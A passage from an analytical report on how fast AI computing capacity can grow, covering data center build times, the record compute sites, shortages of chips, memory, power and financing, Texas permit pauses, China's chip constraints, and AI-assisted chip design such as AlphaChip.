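| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

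Taken together, these figures add roughly a year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute.

Longer projects slow growth if investors wait for results before funding the next expansion. Otherwise, companies could start projects earlier. Nobody knows how much money a thousand times more compute would earn, so Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand in steps of about ten times and look at the returns before paying for the next one. If each step takes longer to build, investors wait longer for evidence and growth slows.

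OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho's best guess is that longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

A simplified calculation shows where a five-year delay could come from. Suppose that a company multiplies its compute by 2.2 in each round of investment, that a round lasts as long as the lead time, and that the lead time is one year today. Then:

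*yearly growth factor = 2.2^(1 ÷ lead time in years)*

Growth falls to about 1.5 times a year when the lead time is two years, and to 1.3 times when it is three. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion, which is 1.8 tenfold increases, would take a little over five years at a constant 2.2 times a year. If the lead time rises steadily by a year per tenfold increase, it would take about ten years, which matches the estimate of 2035.

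If investors don't wait and companies place each order based on a forecast, the same increase in lead times would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by only about 1.8 years, to around 2032. Most of the five-year delay therefore depends on how investors behave rather than on how long construction takes.

Edelman and Ho recognize that better benchmarks or forecasts of economic value could give investors enough confidence to fund the next step before a product earns revenue. Developers can also apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could speed up construction as a national priority. But the estimates exclude the time needed to train workers. An electrician's apprenticeship takes about as long as building a new chip factory, so a shortage of trained workers could add to the delay once companies can no longer hire them away from other work.

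### Compute at the largest site since 2024

Growth at the largest sites shows no sign of slowing so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. The two trends measure slightly different things, since a campus can hold several supercomputers.

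The record has changed hands often:

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fayetteville | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The trend still holds with the June and November 2026 figures, which come from later updates. The record rose almost fifteenfold between September 2024 and late November 2026, a rate of one doubling every seven months.

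Better chips account for part of this growth, so power is a better measure of how quickly construction has scaled up. The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months, growing by a factor of 2.3 each year. If cost per watt is constant, as Epoch AI assumes, the cost of the record site has grown at the same rate, about as fast as OpenAI's compute was growing when Edelman and Ho made their argument.

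Build times did get longer, though, much as predicted. The first phase of xAI's Colossus 1 took about four months and cost $5.3 billion on Epoch AI's estimate. Colossus 2 took up to 16 months to reach $35.8 billion, nearly seven times as much. Two sites are too few to establish a pattern, especially since both reused existing buildings, but they suggest that the argument's weak point is the claim that investors will wait. xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, the same month that Colossus 1 reached 200,000 GPUs. The other six Stargate sites broke ground before Abilene had more than two buildings running.

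The argument could still turn out to be right. It concerns a company's total compute, while the record describes only one site. Most of the money behind the 2026 records was also committed when the sums were smaller. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, Epoch AI's June projections put the record at 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, at Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 5 million by then. If Hyperion is on time, the record will have doubled every seven to eight months since September 2024, only slightly slower than the earlier trend.

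Stargate will be a more direct test. In the simplified calculation above, OpenAI would have about $240 billion of compute at the end of 2028 if growth continued at 2.2 times a year, but only about $105 billion if investors waited. The seven Stargate sites together would hold roughly $170 billion of IT hardware, and OpenAI also uses compute elsewhere, so finishing them on time would count against the slower path, in which investors wait. If they open a year late, their $170 billion would be close to the slower path's figure for the end of 2029.

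### How phased building keeps growth fast

A large campus starts to add compute long before it is complete. The Abilene campus has eight buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power. The first took 16 months from land clearing to operation. The site had one building running in September 2025, two in December, four in May 2026, six in September and probably all eight in November. After the first building opened, another opened every two months on average, though each took far longer than that to build.

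For example, suppose a campus has eight equal buildings, each takes 16 months to build, and crews start a new one every two months. The first opens in month 16 and the last in month 30. The average opening date is month 23, so an operator that uses each building as soon as it opens gets its compute seven months sooner, on average, than one that waits for the whole campus. The operator can also put newer chips in the later buildings.

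Overlapping construction at different sites has a similar effect across the industry. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin opened its first phase in April 2026, about a month later than Epoch AI had forecast. The expected completion date has slipped further, from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that the campus will then have 2,263 MW of IT power, about six times the current 369 MW. During those two years, Microsoft can use the first phase and other companies will open sites of their own. Total compute depends more on how many buildings open each month than on how long the oldest unfinished one has been under construction.

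Phasing works less well when many buildings depend on the same piece of equipment. Abilene's first two buildings could start early because the site already had a 200 MW substation, but the other six needed a new 1 GW one. At Prometheus, 12 of Meta's tents looked complete in August 2026 but were still waiting for power. Epoch AI expects six of them to start running around the end of November. The other six depend on a gas plant that isn't due until the third quarter of 2028, so they could stand idle for almost two years.

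## Which input is scarcest: chips, power, construction or money

In the United States in late 2026, powered data centers and AI chips are both in short supply, and memory is the tightest part of the chip supply. The largest companies can still raise the money to expand, although they now spend more than their businesses bring in. China can build data centers cheaply but can't make or buy enough good chips to fill them.

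### How to tell which input limits growth

An input limits growth if more of it, with nothing else changed, would produce more running compute. For chips and sites, the relation is roughly:

*new running compute = the smaller of (compute of the chips delivered, IT power opened × compute per unit of IT power)*

Suppose builders open data centers with 10 GW of IT power in a year. If factories deliver enough chips to use 12 GW, the extra chips go into storage, and another chip factory would only add to the surplus. If factories deliver enough chips for only 8 GW, 2 GW of the new capacity sits unused, and faster construction would not increase the compute in use.

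Idle inputs are the most direct evidence of which input is scarcest. Chips in storage suggest a shortage of sites, while empty halls with working power suggest a shortage of chips or customers. But because companies try to time their orders so that chips and buildings arrive together, even a severe shortage may leave little idle.

Prices and waiting times help to show which input is scarcest. A sharp price rise means that demand has outgrown supply, although AI companies may still get all they want by outbidding other buyers. A long wait means that a shortage will take time to fix, but it doesn't delay a company that ordered early enough.

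These tests matter only if the compute already running is scarce, as it was in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages because its server capacity had fallen behind demand. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports a May finding that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

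A single company's compute can still grow faster than the total supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they can expand by outbidding other buyers. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year, while the computing power of all AI chips sold is growing about 2.5-fold.

### From the GPU shortage of 2023 to the memory shortage of 2026

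The investor Tomasz Tunguz has compiled statements by company heads about scarce capacity and price data on the successive shortages. The table combines these with later news about Microsoft.

| Date | Evidence | What was scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Renting an H100 on demand costs more than $9 an hour | Finished GPUs |
| February 2025 | Sam Altman says OpenAI is out of GPUs | GPUs, or sites to run them |
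| March 2025 | Safra Catz says Oracle is turning customers away or making them wait | Running compute |
| October 2025 | Satya Nadella says Microsoft lacks powered buildings for its chips | Sites |
| February 2026 | Sundar Pichai says Alphabet worries about power, land and supply chains | Several inputs |
| Spring 2026 | Micron's memory prices rise more than 60 percent in a quarter | Memory |
| October 2026 | Microsoft says suppliers delivered computing capacity late | Sites, servers or both |

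The 2023 chip shortage was in manufacturing, especially packaging. It has since eased for that generation of chips. Newkirk and colleagues used a market price of $2.40 an hour for an H100 in 2026, about 73 percent below the 2023 peak. Newer GPUs account for some of the drop, but the price would not have fallen so far if H100s were still severely scarce.

Most of the statements from 2025 don't distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of sites. A company that is out of GPUs may lack the chips or a place to run them. Nadella's statement is more useful because he said what was idle and what was missing.

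Techzine's *Satya Nadella* reports that Nadella was asked, on a podcast with Altman, about a possible surplus of compute in the next two or three years. He answered that a company unable to build fast enough near a source of power "may" end up with chips that it can't plug in. TechRadar quotes him as adding, "in fact, that is my problem today." He said that he was short of "warm shells", buildings with power and other infrastructure already in place, not chips.

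Some shortened versions of the quotation merge the hypothetical with the admission, but the meaning is the same. Nadella had a reason to reassure investors that there was no glut, and he gives no number of chips in the quoted remarks. Still, the remarks show that sites were the limit for one of the world's largest chip buyers in late 2025.

Memory became the next serious shortage. Tunguz traces it to a glut after the pandemic, when manufacturers lost money and cut production by up to 40 percent. They then converted factory space to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type used in AI chips. Each gigabyte of HBM takes the wafer capacity of about three gigabytes of ordinary server memory, which AI servers also need.

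The shortage spread to other server parts. Contract prices for business solid-state drives rose 80 percent in one quarter. Intel's average price for a server processor rose 27 percent in a year, partly because AI agents spend much of their time running code and calling other software, which requires more ordinary processors per GPU. Western Digital and Seagate had sold all the large hard drives they could make in 2026. In February 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he expected no relief until 2028.

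Judged by price increases, memory is far scarcer than buildings, since US data center construction costs rose only 13 percent in all of 2026. Tunguz considers the building the fastest-rising cost, but he relies on the price per square foot, which rising power density can inflate.

The supply of AI chips seems to have kept growing despite the memory shortage. Chip makers can outbid phone and PC makers for memory, much as data-center owners outbid homebuilders for electricians. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000.

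Builders have to keep up with the supply of chips. If compute per watt improves by about 40 percent a year, as it has at the record sites, then adding 2.5 times as much new compute each year as the year before would require the industry to open almost 80 percent more IT power each year than the year before.

It shows signs of struggling to do so. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion between July and September 2026, against a forecast of $50 billion, because some outside providers delivered computing capacity late, according to the Taiwanese news report *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (UDN, 2026). These providers rent out GPUs that are already installed, so the delay could have come from buildings, power or server parts. The cause is clearer at Meta's Prometheus campus, where finished halls are waiting for gas plants.

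The share of Microsoft's spending that went to short-lived equipment such as chips also rose, from 50 percent a year earlier to about 75 percent in that quarter. This could mean that Microsoft has more powered halls to fill than it did when Nadella complained, or that servers have become more expensive. The company's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, did mention memory and storage costs when she explained its spending plans.

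The limit therefore seems to have moved from chips to sites in 2025, and to have included both by 2026. Large stocks of idle chips or empty powered halls in the US are hard to find in recent reports, as one would expect if companies are short of both and order them together. A big increase in either chips or sites would then soon run into a shortage of the other.

### Chip design and chip manufacture

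Manufacturing, not design, limited the supply of chips in these shortages. If design had been the limit, factories would have had spare capacity and nothing worth making, or customers would have left current chips unsold while they waited for better ones. Neither happened. In 2023, for example, NVIDIA had a finished design that customers badly wanted, but it couldn't get enough units made.

Better chip designs can still get more compute from a scarce input. A chip with more performance per watt gets more compute from a site with limited power, and a chip that needs less memory for the same work gets more from a limited memory supply. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a quarter when the number of chips rose 65 percent, which implies about 21 percent more compute per chip. Most of the growth came from more chips, and the rest came from the shift to a more powerful model.

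Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, shows how hard it can be to separate the two. Epoch AI compares its output with NVIDIA's using the amount of HBM that each company can get and the compute that each gets from a gigabyte of it. If memory limits both companies:

*total compute produced = usable memory × compute per gigabyte of memory*

In 2026, NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and nearly three times as much compute per gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much compute in total. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but the gap in compute per gigabyte to widen to nine times. If Huawei then smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have about as much memory as NVIDIA but still produce only about 11 percent as much compute.

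That is partly a design problem and partly a manufacturing problem. Huawei has to use older manufacturing processes, which fit fewer transistors into the same area. It hopes to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but the first chip to use that technique isn't due until 2030. AI tools could help Huawei's engineers with the design but would not give the company a more advanced factory.

### Whether money is running out

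Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their full-year forecasts and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. The total is approximate because Microsoft's $170 billion share covers the twelve months to June 2027, according to UDN.

Only part of this money goes to construction. Alphabet said that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and network equipment, and the other 35 percent went to data centers.

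The companies have repeatedly raised their spending plans. Analysts' forecasts of AI capital spending for 2026 rose by about half, from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026). This suggests that money was not the limit during those months.

However, the companies' own cash no longer covers these plans. Epoch AI examined the accounts of the same four companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending grew about 70 percent a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, grew about 23 percent. If these trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

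From January to September 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). A year earlier, they had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

A company can keep building after it reaches that point. All five remained profitable in Epoch AI's analysis, because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its lifetime. They have also cut share buybacks by 83 percent, to $13.6 billion. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports, and Meta plans to raise $97.5 billion the same way.

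The shortfall could grow quickly, though. If the five companies' spending and cash flow continue at their pace from the first nine months for a full year, and spending then keeps growing at 70 percent a year and cash flow at 23 percent, the shortfall would be about $370 billion in the following year and over $1 trillion the year after that. Investors could probably fund the first amount, but it is much less certain that they could fund the second.

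Some investors are already worried. The four largest companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter results, and Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report. Alphabet still expects to spend much more in 2027 and has committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

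AI developers have much less cash of their own, which makes Anthropic a stronger test. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how it funded a $50 billion expansion that it announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Others borrowed nearly $50 billion to build and equip the sites, in two parts:

- A specially created company arranged $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years.
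- Developers of five data centers borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of IT capacity. They rent it to a cloud company called Fluidstack, which supplies it to Anthropic.

Lenders accepted the risk partly because larger companies agreed to cover some of the losses. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, backs $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google backs Fluidstack's rent. The largest part of the Broadcom-backed debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5 percent, partly because those lenders are also repaid last.

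The construction loans come to $10.6 billion per gigawatt. If these sites cost the usual $13 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt to build, lenders covered about 70 to 80 percent of the construction cost before the buildings existed. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in AI compute. It regards a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment as one of the scarce things that developers need the money to buy.

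That conclusion is sound for 2026, but it depends heavily on the guarantors. Broadcom backs 87 percent of the chip debt, and the guarantees from Broadcom and Google cost those companies little only as long as Anthropic and Fluidstack pay. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $9.1 billion more than it generated in the third quarter. The study came out in August, before share prices fell in October. The arrangement may be harder to repeat for ten times the amount.

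Smaller cloud companies already see capital as the primary bottleneck, according to The Information's account of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies borrow to buy GPUs, which they then rent out, and lenders have less reason to trust them than to trust Alphabet or Microsoft. Their difficulties can also affect Microsoft, which rents capacity from both Nebius and CoreWeave.

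### Permission to build

A developer with enough money may still not get permission to build. Martucci reports growing public opposition to data centers in the United States over water, energy costs and quality of life nearby. The most important dispute so far is in Texas, which has three of the seven Stargate sites and some of the shortest waits for a grid connection.

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for large users while officials audited data center projects, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause was narrower than the halt on all new data centers that Abbott described. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, said it could only stop connections of 75 MW or more, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Projects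 with their own power plants or outside ERCOT's territory could go ahead. About 300 large projects faced possible delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

Abbott closed much of that gap on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audit was complete. Developers who want to avoid the grid by building on-site gas plants need air permits from this agency. Some permits went through anyway. The agency then suspended them, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

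The agency resumed processing permits in mid-November, after hearing that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how the projects would affect communities. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The wider dispute continues, as ERCOT is due to report its full findings on December 10 and state regulators plan to discuss them a week later. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium once she takes office in January, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*.

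The pause has probably had little effect so far on the amount of compute in operation. It applied to projects that still needed approval, and most of those were years from opening. The last two buildings at Abilene already had their power supply and probably started up during the pause. A four-month pause delays a new site by about four months at most, and by less if the developer would have spent that time waiting for transformers.

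A moratorium lasting years would matter more, although mainly after 2028. Developers could move to other states, but they might wait longer for a grid connection there and could meet the same opposition, as in Lordstown, Ohio.

### China's shortage of chips

China shows what happens when sites are cheap and chips are scarce. A data center there costs about $6 million per megawatt to build, compared with $10 million in the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. (The American figure is lower than Turner & Townsend's latest one, but the gap would be wider with the newer number.)

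ChinaTalk compares two imaginary 400 MW sites, one with NVIDIA's GB200 racks and the other with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems:

| | American site | Chinese site |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Hardware cost | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Power per system | 145 kW | 600 kW |
| Systems that fit | 2,154 | 520 |
| Relative training performance | 100 | 52 |

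The Chinese site costs about a third less but delivers about half the compute. The American site therefore gets roughly 33 percent more compute per dollar, or about 12 percent more at Bernstein's higher price of $3.4 million for each GB200 rack. The lower construction cost nearly makes up for the weaker chips, but only if a Chinese company can get them.

ChinaTalk reports that many Chinese data centers are idle because they lack advanced chips and because demand for AI has been slow to arrive. It also reports that the internet company Tencent cut its capital spending by 25 percent in one year because it couldn't get enough chips. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, has described the reverse problem, in which chips sit unused because there aren't enough data centers ready to run them.

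Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI puts that at 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, though the share is closer to 5.5 percent using the latest figure for Colossus 2. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 720 for the H100s Colossus 1 was using in 2024.

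Construction at Horinger hasn't been especially quick. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023, the first building opened 20 months later, and the site took 34 months to reach 170 MW. One building was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from several cooling towers, but didn't start running until about May 2026. A shortage of chips or the missing cooling equipment could explain the wait. Only about 76 percent of the racks in the surrounding data center district are reportedly in use, which fits better with a shortage of chips or customers than of buildings.

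If China imported enough chips, it might fill its idle halls and run short of powered buildings too. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that argues for keeping export controls, estimates that three million of NVIDIA's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. ChinaTalk estimates that each chip needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and its network, so three million would need around 4 GW of IT power. That is more than 20 times what Horinger has now.

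## What automated chip design speeds up, and how new chips reach existing sites

AI tools can speed up chip design and also produce better chips. A chip that does more work per watt adds compute at every site that installs it, including sites that opened years ago. Finishing a design sooner does not add factory capacity or open new data centers.

Replacing old servers takes little construction if the new racks suit the existing halls. However, few servers at large AI sites are due for replacement because most of these sites are new, so most new chips still need new buildings.

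### The stages of chip design

Designing a chip takes 18 to 36 months for the most advanced manufacturing processes and 12 to 24 months for older ones, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, a startup that promises faster design, so it has a reason to overstate these times. OpenAI's Richard Ho gave a narrower range of 18 months to two years.

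Public figures for the individual stages are scarce. The table is a rough sketch of how an 18-month project might run:

| Stage | What engineers do | Illustrative timing |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choose the computing units, memory and connections | Months 1 to 4 |
| Logic | Describe the circuits in RTL code | Months 4 to 10 |
| Verification | Check that the code behaves as intended | Months 5 to 17 |
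| Physical layout | Turn the code into gates, place them and route the wires | Months 10 to 17 |
| Sign-off and tape-out | Make final checks on timing, power and factory rules, then release the files | Months 17 to 18 |

For OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, about seven months passed between the first hires and the first RTL code, and nine more between that code and tape-out.

Because the stages overlap, a tool that speeds up only one of them may save little time. If AI did the layout in this sketch in a week instead of seven months, verification would still run until month 17, so tape-out would be only slightly earlier.

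Design is also a small part of what AI chips cost. Sequoia Capital puts the average cost of designing a chip for a 3-nanometer process at $600 million to $650 million, of which 50 to 70 percent is labor. The whole design cost is less than 3 percent of the $25 billion of IT hardware in a one-gigawatt site. Cheaper design therefore matters most for specialized chips that sell in small numbers.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

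In 2018, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini started the project at Google that became AlphaChip. It automates *floor planning*, the part of physical layout that determines where a chip's components go. A single block of a chip can have millions of components to place and connect.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which the program tries a layout, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast interview, Goldie says the first version optimized a simple estimate of wire length that academic papers use. This annoyed Google's chip engineers, who cared about the final wiring, timing, power and area. AlphaChip's developers and the engineers then developed quick approximations of those measures for training, and checked the finished layouts with commercial software.

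Some of AlphaChip's layouts were curved or donut-shaped, which shortened the wires but would have seemed too complex and risky for a person to try. Google divides each of its TPU chips into dozens of blocks, and each block's engineers could choose AlphaChip's layout or their own. Goldie says they chose AlphaChip's for a larger share of the chip in each generation.

Sequoia Capital says that floor planning went from months to hours. *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, an article in the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, reports that development time went from years to hours. Sequoia's claim is the credible one, because AlphaChip does only floor planning and a chip still has to go through all the other stages.

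Whether AlphaChip beats other software is disputed. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published by Google researchers in *Nature* in 2021, reported that the method produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers in under six hours. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the parts that Google had not released, tested the method on public designs, and found that an older optimization technique and a commercial tool generally did better. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at Synopsys, which sells competing software, argued in 2024 that Google's paper left out details that others would need to check it.

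Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the step in which AlphaChip trains on earlier chips, and had used far less computing power. *Nature* attached a warning to the AlphaChip paper in 2023, then removed it in 2024 and published an addendum from the Google team.

Both sides could be partly right, because AlphaChip may do well on a new TPU after training on blocks from several earlier generations, and poorly on unfamiliar designs without that training. Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts in four generations of working chips is good evidence that the layouts are sound, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative, or how much faster or more efficient a whole TPU became.

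### What AI agents have improved since 2025

Newer tools use language models to rewrite the RTL code, which comes before layout. OpenAI began using its o3-mini model on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025. Its engineers estimate that changes its models proposed reduced the area of the basic circuits by about 13 percent in the chip's vector unit and 10 percent in its matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15 percent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI says tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

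OpenAI also worked with AMD, NVIDIA's main American rival in GPUs. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14 percent in power, performance and area on AMD's flagship GPU design, compared with a version engineers had already heavily optimized. AMD has included some of the changes in a chip it sent for manufacture.

Amazon's agents helped produce a circuit that was nearly 30 percent more energy efficient, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, said the company wants agents that can work for a week with little human help.

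These results are better evidence than a forecast, especially where a customer has put the changes into production. But the companies chose which results to publish, and "up to 14 percent" is the best case. Amazon's figure covers a single circuit, which may use only a small part of the chip's power.

The effect on a data center also depends on how engineers use the improvement. If a GPU becomes 14 percent faster at the same power, and its memory and network keep up, the site gains 14 percent more compute. If the GPU instead runs at the same speed on less power, for the same 14 percent gain in performance per watt, the site gains only about 8 percent, because GPUs use about 57 percent of the IT power in Epoch AI's breakdown.

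### The aims of Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google, later worked at Anthropic, and founded Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025. The startup wants to use AI to speed up every stage of chip design, according to its launch announcement (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). It plans to sell first to companies that already design chips, such as NVIDIA and AMD, and later to companies that have no chip designers.

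Elektroniktidningen describes automating a narrower set of steps, those that come after the architecture, RTL code and verification are finished. Verification can therefore still delay a chip, even if layout takes no time.

Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that Goldie has talked about designing a chip in a week, which would make it worthwhile to design chips for uses such as space or virtual reality. This is still an aim. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* reports that the company had no commercial chip and no public benchmarks when it raised $300 million in January 2026. It has since released a language model related to the one behind its design platform. The main result in Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* is a score on a coding test, which is weak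 evidence of how well the platform designs chips.

From 2023 to 2026, customers wanted more of the existing chips than factories could make. Those shortages don't support the claim in Ricursive Intelligence's funding announcement (2026) that slow, expensive chip design is "the primary bottleneck to AI progress". When asked about the bottlenecks on the Sequoia Capital podcast, Goldie argued more convincingly that hardware designed together with AI models could get more useful work from the same resources.

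She has also said that demand for compute will grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, and that the industry should not build 10,000 times more data centers to meet it. She is right that better chips would have to provide much of such an increase, but that would be hard to achieve. If power grew 2.3-fold a year, as it has at the record sites, it would rise about 64-fold in five years. Compute per watt would then have to rise about 155-fold, or 2.7-fold a year, compared with a recent pace of about 1.4-fold a year.

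### What faster design leaves unchanged

After tape-out, a chip takes at least 12 months to reach volume production and a data center. Design takes 18 to 36 months, so the whole process takes 30 to 48 months. If design took a week, the whole process would take about 12 months. Chips would then reach data centers 2.5 to 4 times sooner, even though design would be more than 70 times faster.

Shorter design projects would not necessarily bring out new chips 2.5 to 4 times as often. Companies already work on several generations at once, so they can release chips more often than the length of one project suggests. Mirhoseini points to a different benefit, a better fit between chips and current AI methods. Engineers who start a three-year design have to guess what models will need in three years, and a shorter project makes that guess easier.

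More designs don't necessarily lead to more chips, because they compete for the same wafers and packaging lines. At $20 million for a set of masks, a company that sent a new design to the factory every week would also spend about $1 billion a year on masks alone.

Better design can reduce the need for scarce parts. Amazon's new Trainium3SR chip has more on-chip memory and relies less on external memory, according to Khaleej Times. A group of these chips can hold an entire AI model without using external memory. That could ease demand for high-bandwidth memory, though on-chip memory takes up wafer space, which is also scarce.

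### Running compute as power times efficiency

Two factors determine how much compute a site can run:

*running compute = installed IT power × compute per watt*

Construction adds power capacity, and better chips add compute per megawatt. In March 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle campus had 910 MW of IT power and about 690,000 H100-equivalents. In June, xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 MW and about 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 had only 4 percent more power but about 60 percent more compute, because its chips provide about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 760 at New Carlisle.

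The site with the most power can therefore differ from the site with the most compute. By November, New Carlisle led in power, with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while Colossus 2 led in compute.

H100-equivalents are based on each chip's maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, so they don't capture some design gains. For example, a chip that fetches data faster can keep its arithmetic units busier and do more useful work without raising its maximum speed.

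The same identity divides past growth between construction and chips. The record for compute at one site has doubled every 7 months and the record for power every 10. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and the contribution of power is:

*share of growth from power = (1 ÷ 10) ÷ (1 ÷ 7) = 70 percent*

The other 30 percent comes from compute per watt, which doubles about every 23 months at these rates, or grows 1.43-fold a year.

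The two trends cover almost the same period. Epoch AI fits the compute trend to records from August 2024 to May 2026 and the power trend to records from August 2024 to June 2026.

The 70 percent figure is still rough, because the power trend is based on only six records. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.9-fold to 2.7-fold growth in power a year. Across that range, power's contribution is between 54 and 83 percent if the compute trend is held fixed.

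Power's share of the growth also depends on the starting point. Google's Papillion site in Nebraska held the records for both power and compute in August 2024, with 237 MW and about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Power accounts for 53 percent of the growth from Papillion to Colossus 2 in June 2026, compared with 71 percent if the starting point is Colossus 1 in February 2025.

The two series are also not independent, because Epoch AI calculates most of its compute estimates from a site's power and the efficiency of the chips it probably uses. The split therefore depends partly on assumptions about those chips. An earlier dataset gives similar results over a longer period. The performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every 9 months between 2019 and 2025, and Epoch AI finds that their power requirements doubled every 13 months. At those rates, increased power accounts for 69 percent of the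 growth in performance.

Compute per watt would matter more if construction slowed. The sites that Epoch AI expects to set power records in 2028 have only about half the power that the trend predicts. In a separate fit that includes these projections, power grows 1.5-fold a year from mid-2026. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown. If power did grow that slowly, compute per watt would have to grow 2.2-fold a year to keep the compute record on trend. At the current rate of 1.43-fold a year, the record would double about every 11 months instead of every 7.

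### Replacing servers in an existing site

An operator that replaces old servers with new ones can keep the site's grid connection, substation, transformers and generators, which take the longest to get.

The potential gain is large at older sites. Papillion still had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same 237 MW could support about 280,000, or 3.5 times as many. (The building's cooling might not allow this, and satellite images can't show whether Google has already replaced some of the servers.)

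Replacement has a hidden cost, because the operator loses the compute of servers that still work. Suppose an operator can either replace the servers at a full site or put new ones in a new building. The new building adds to the bill, but it lets the old servers keep running. Replacement gives cheaper additional compute when:

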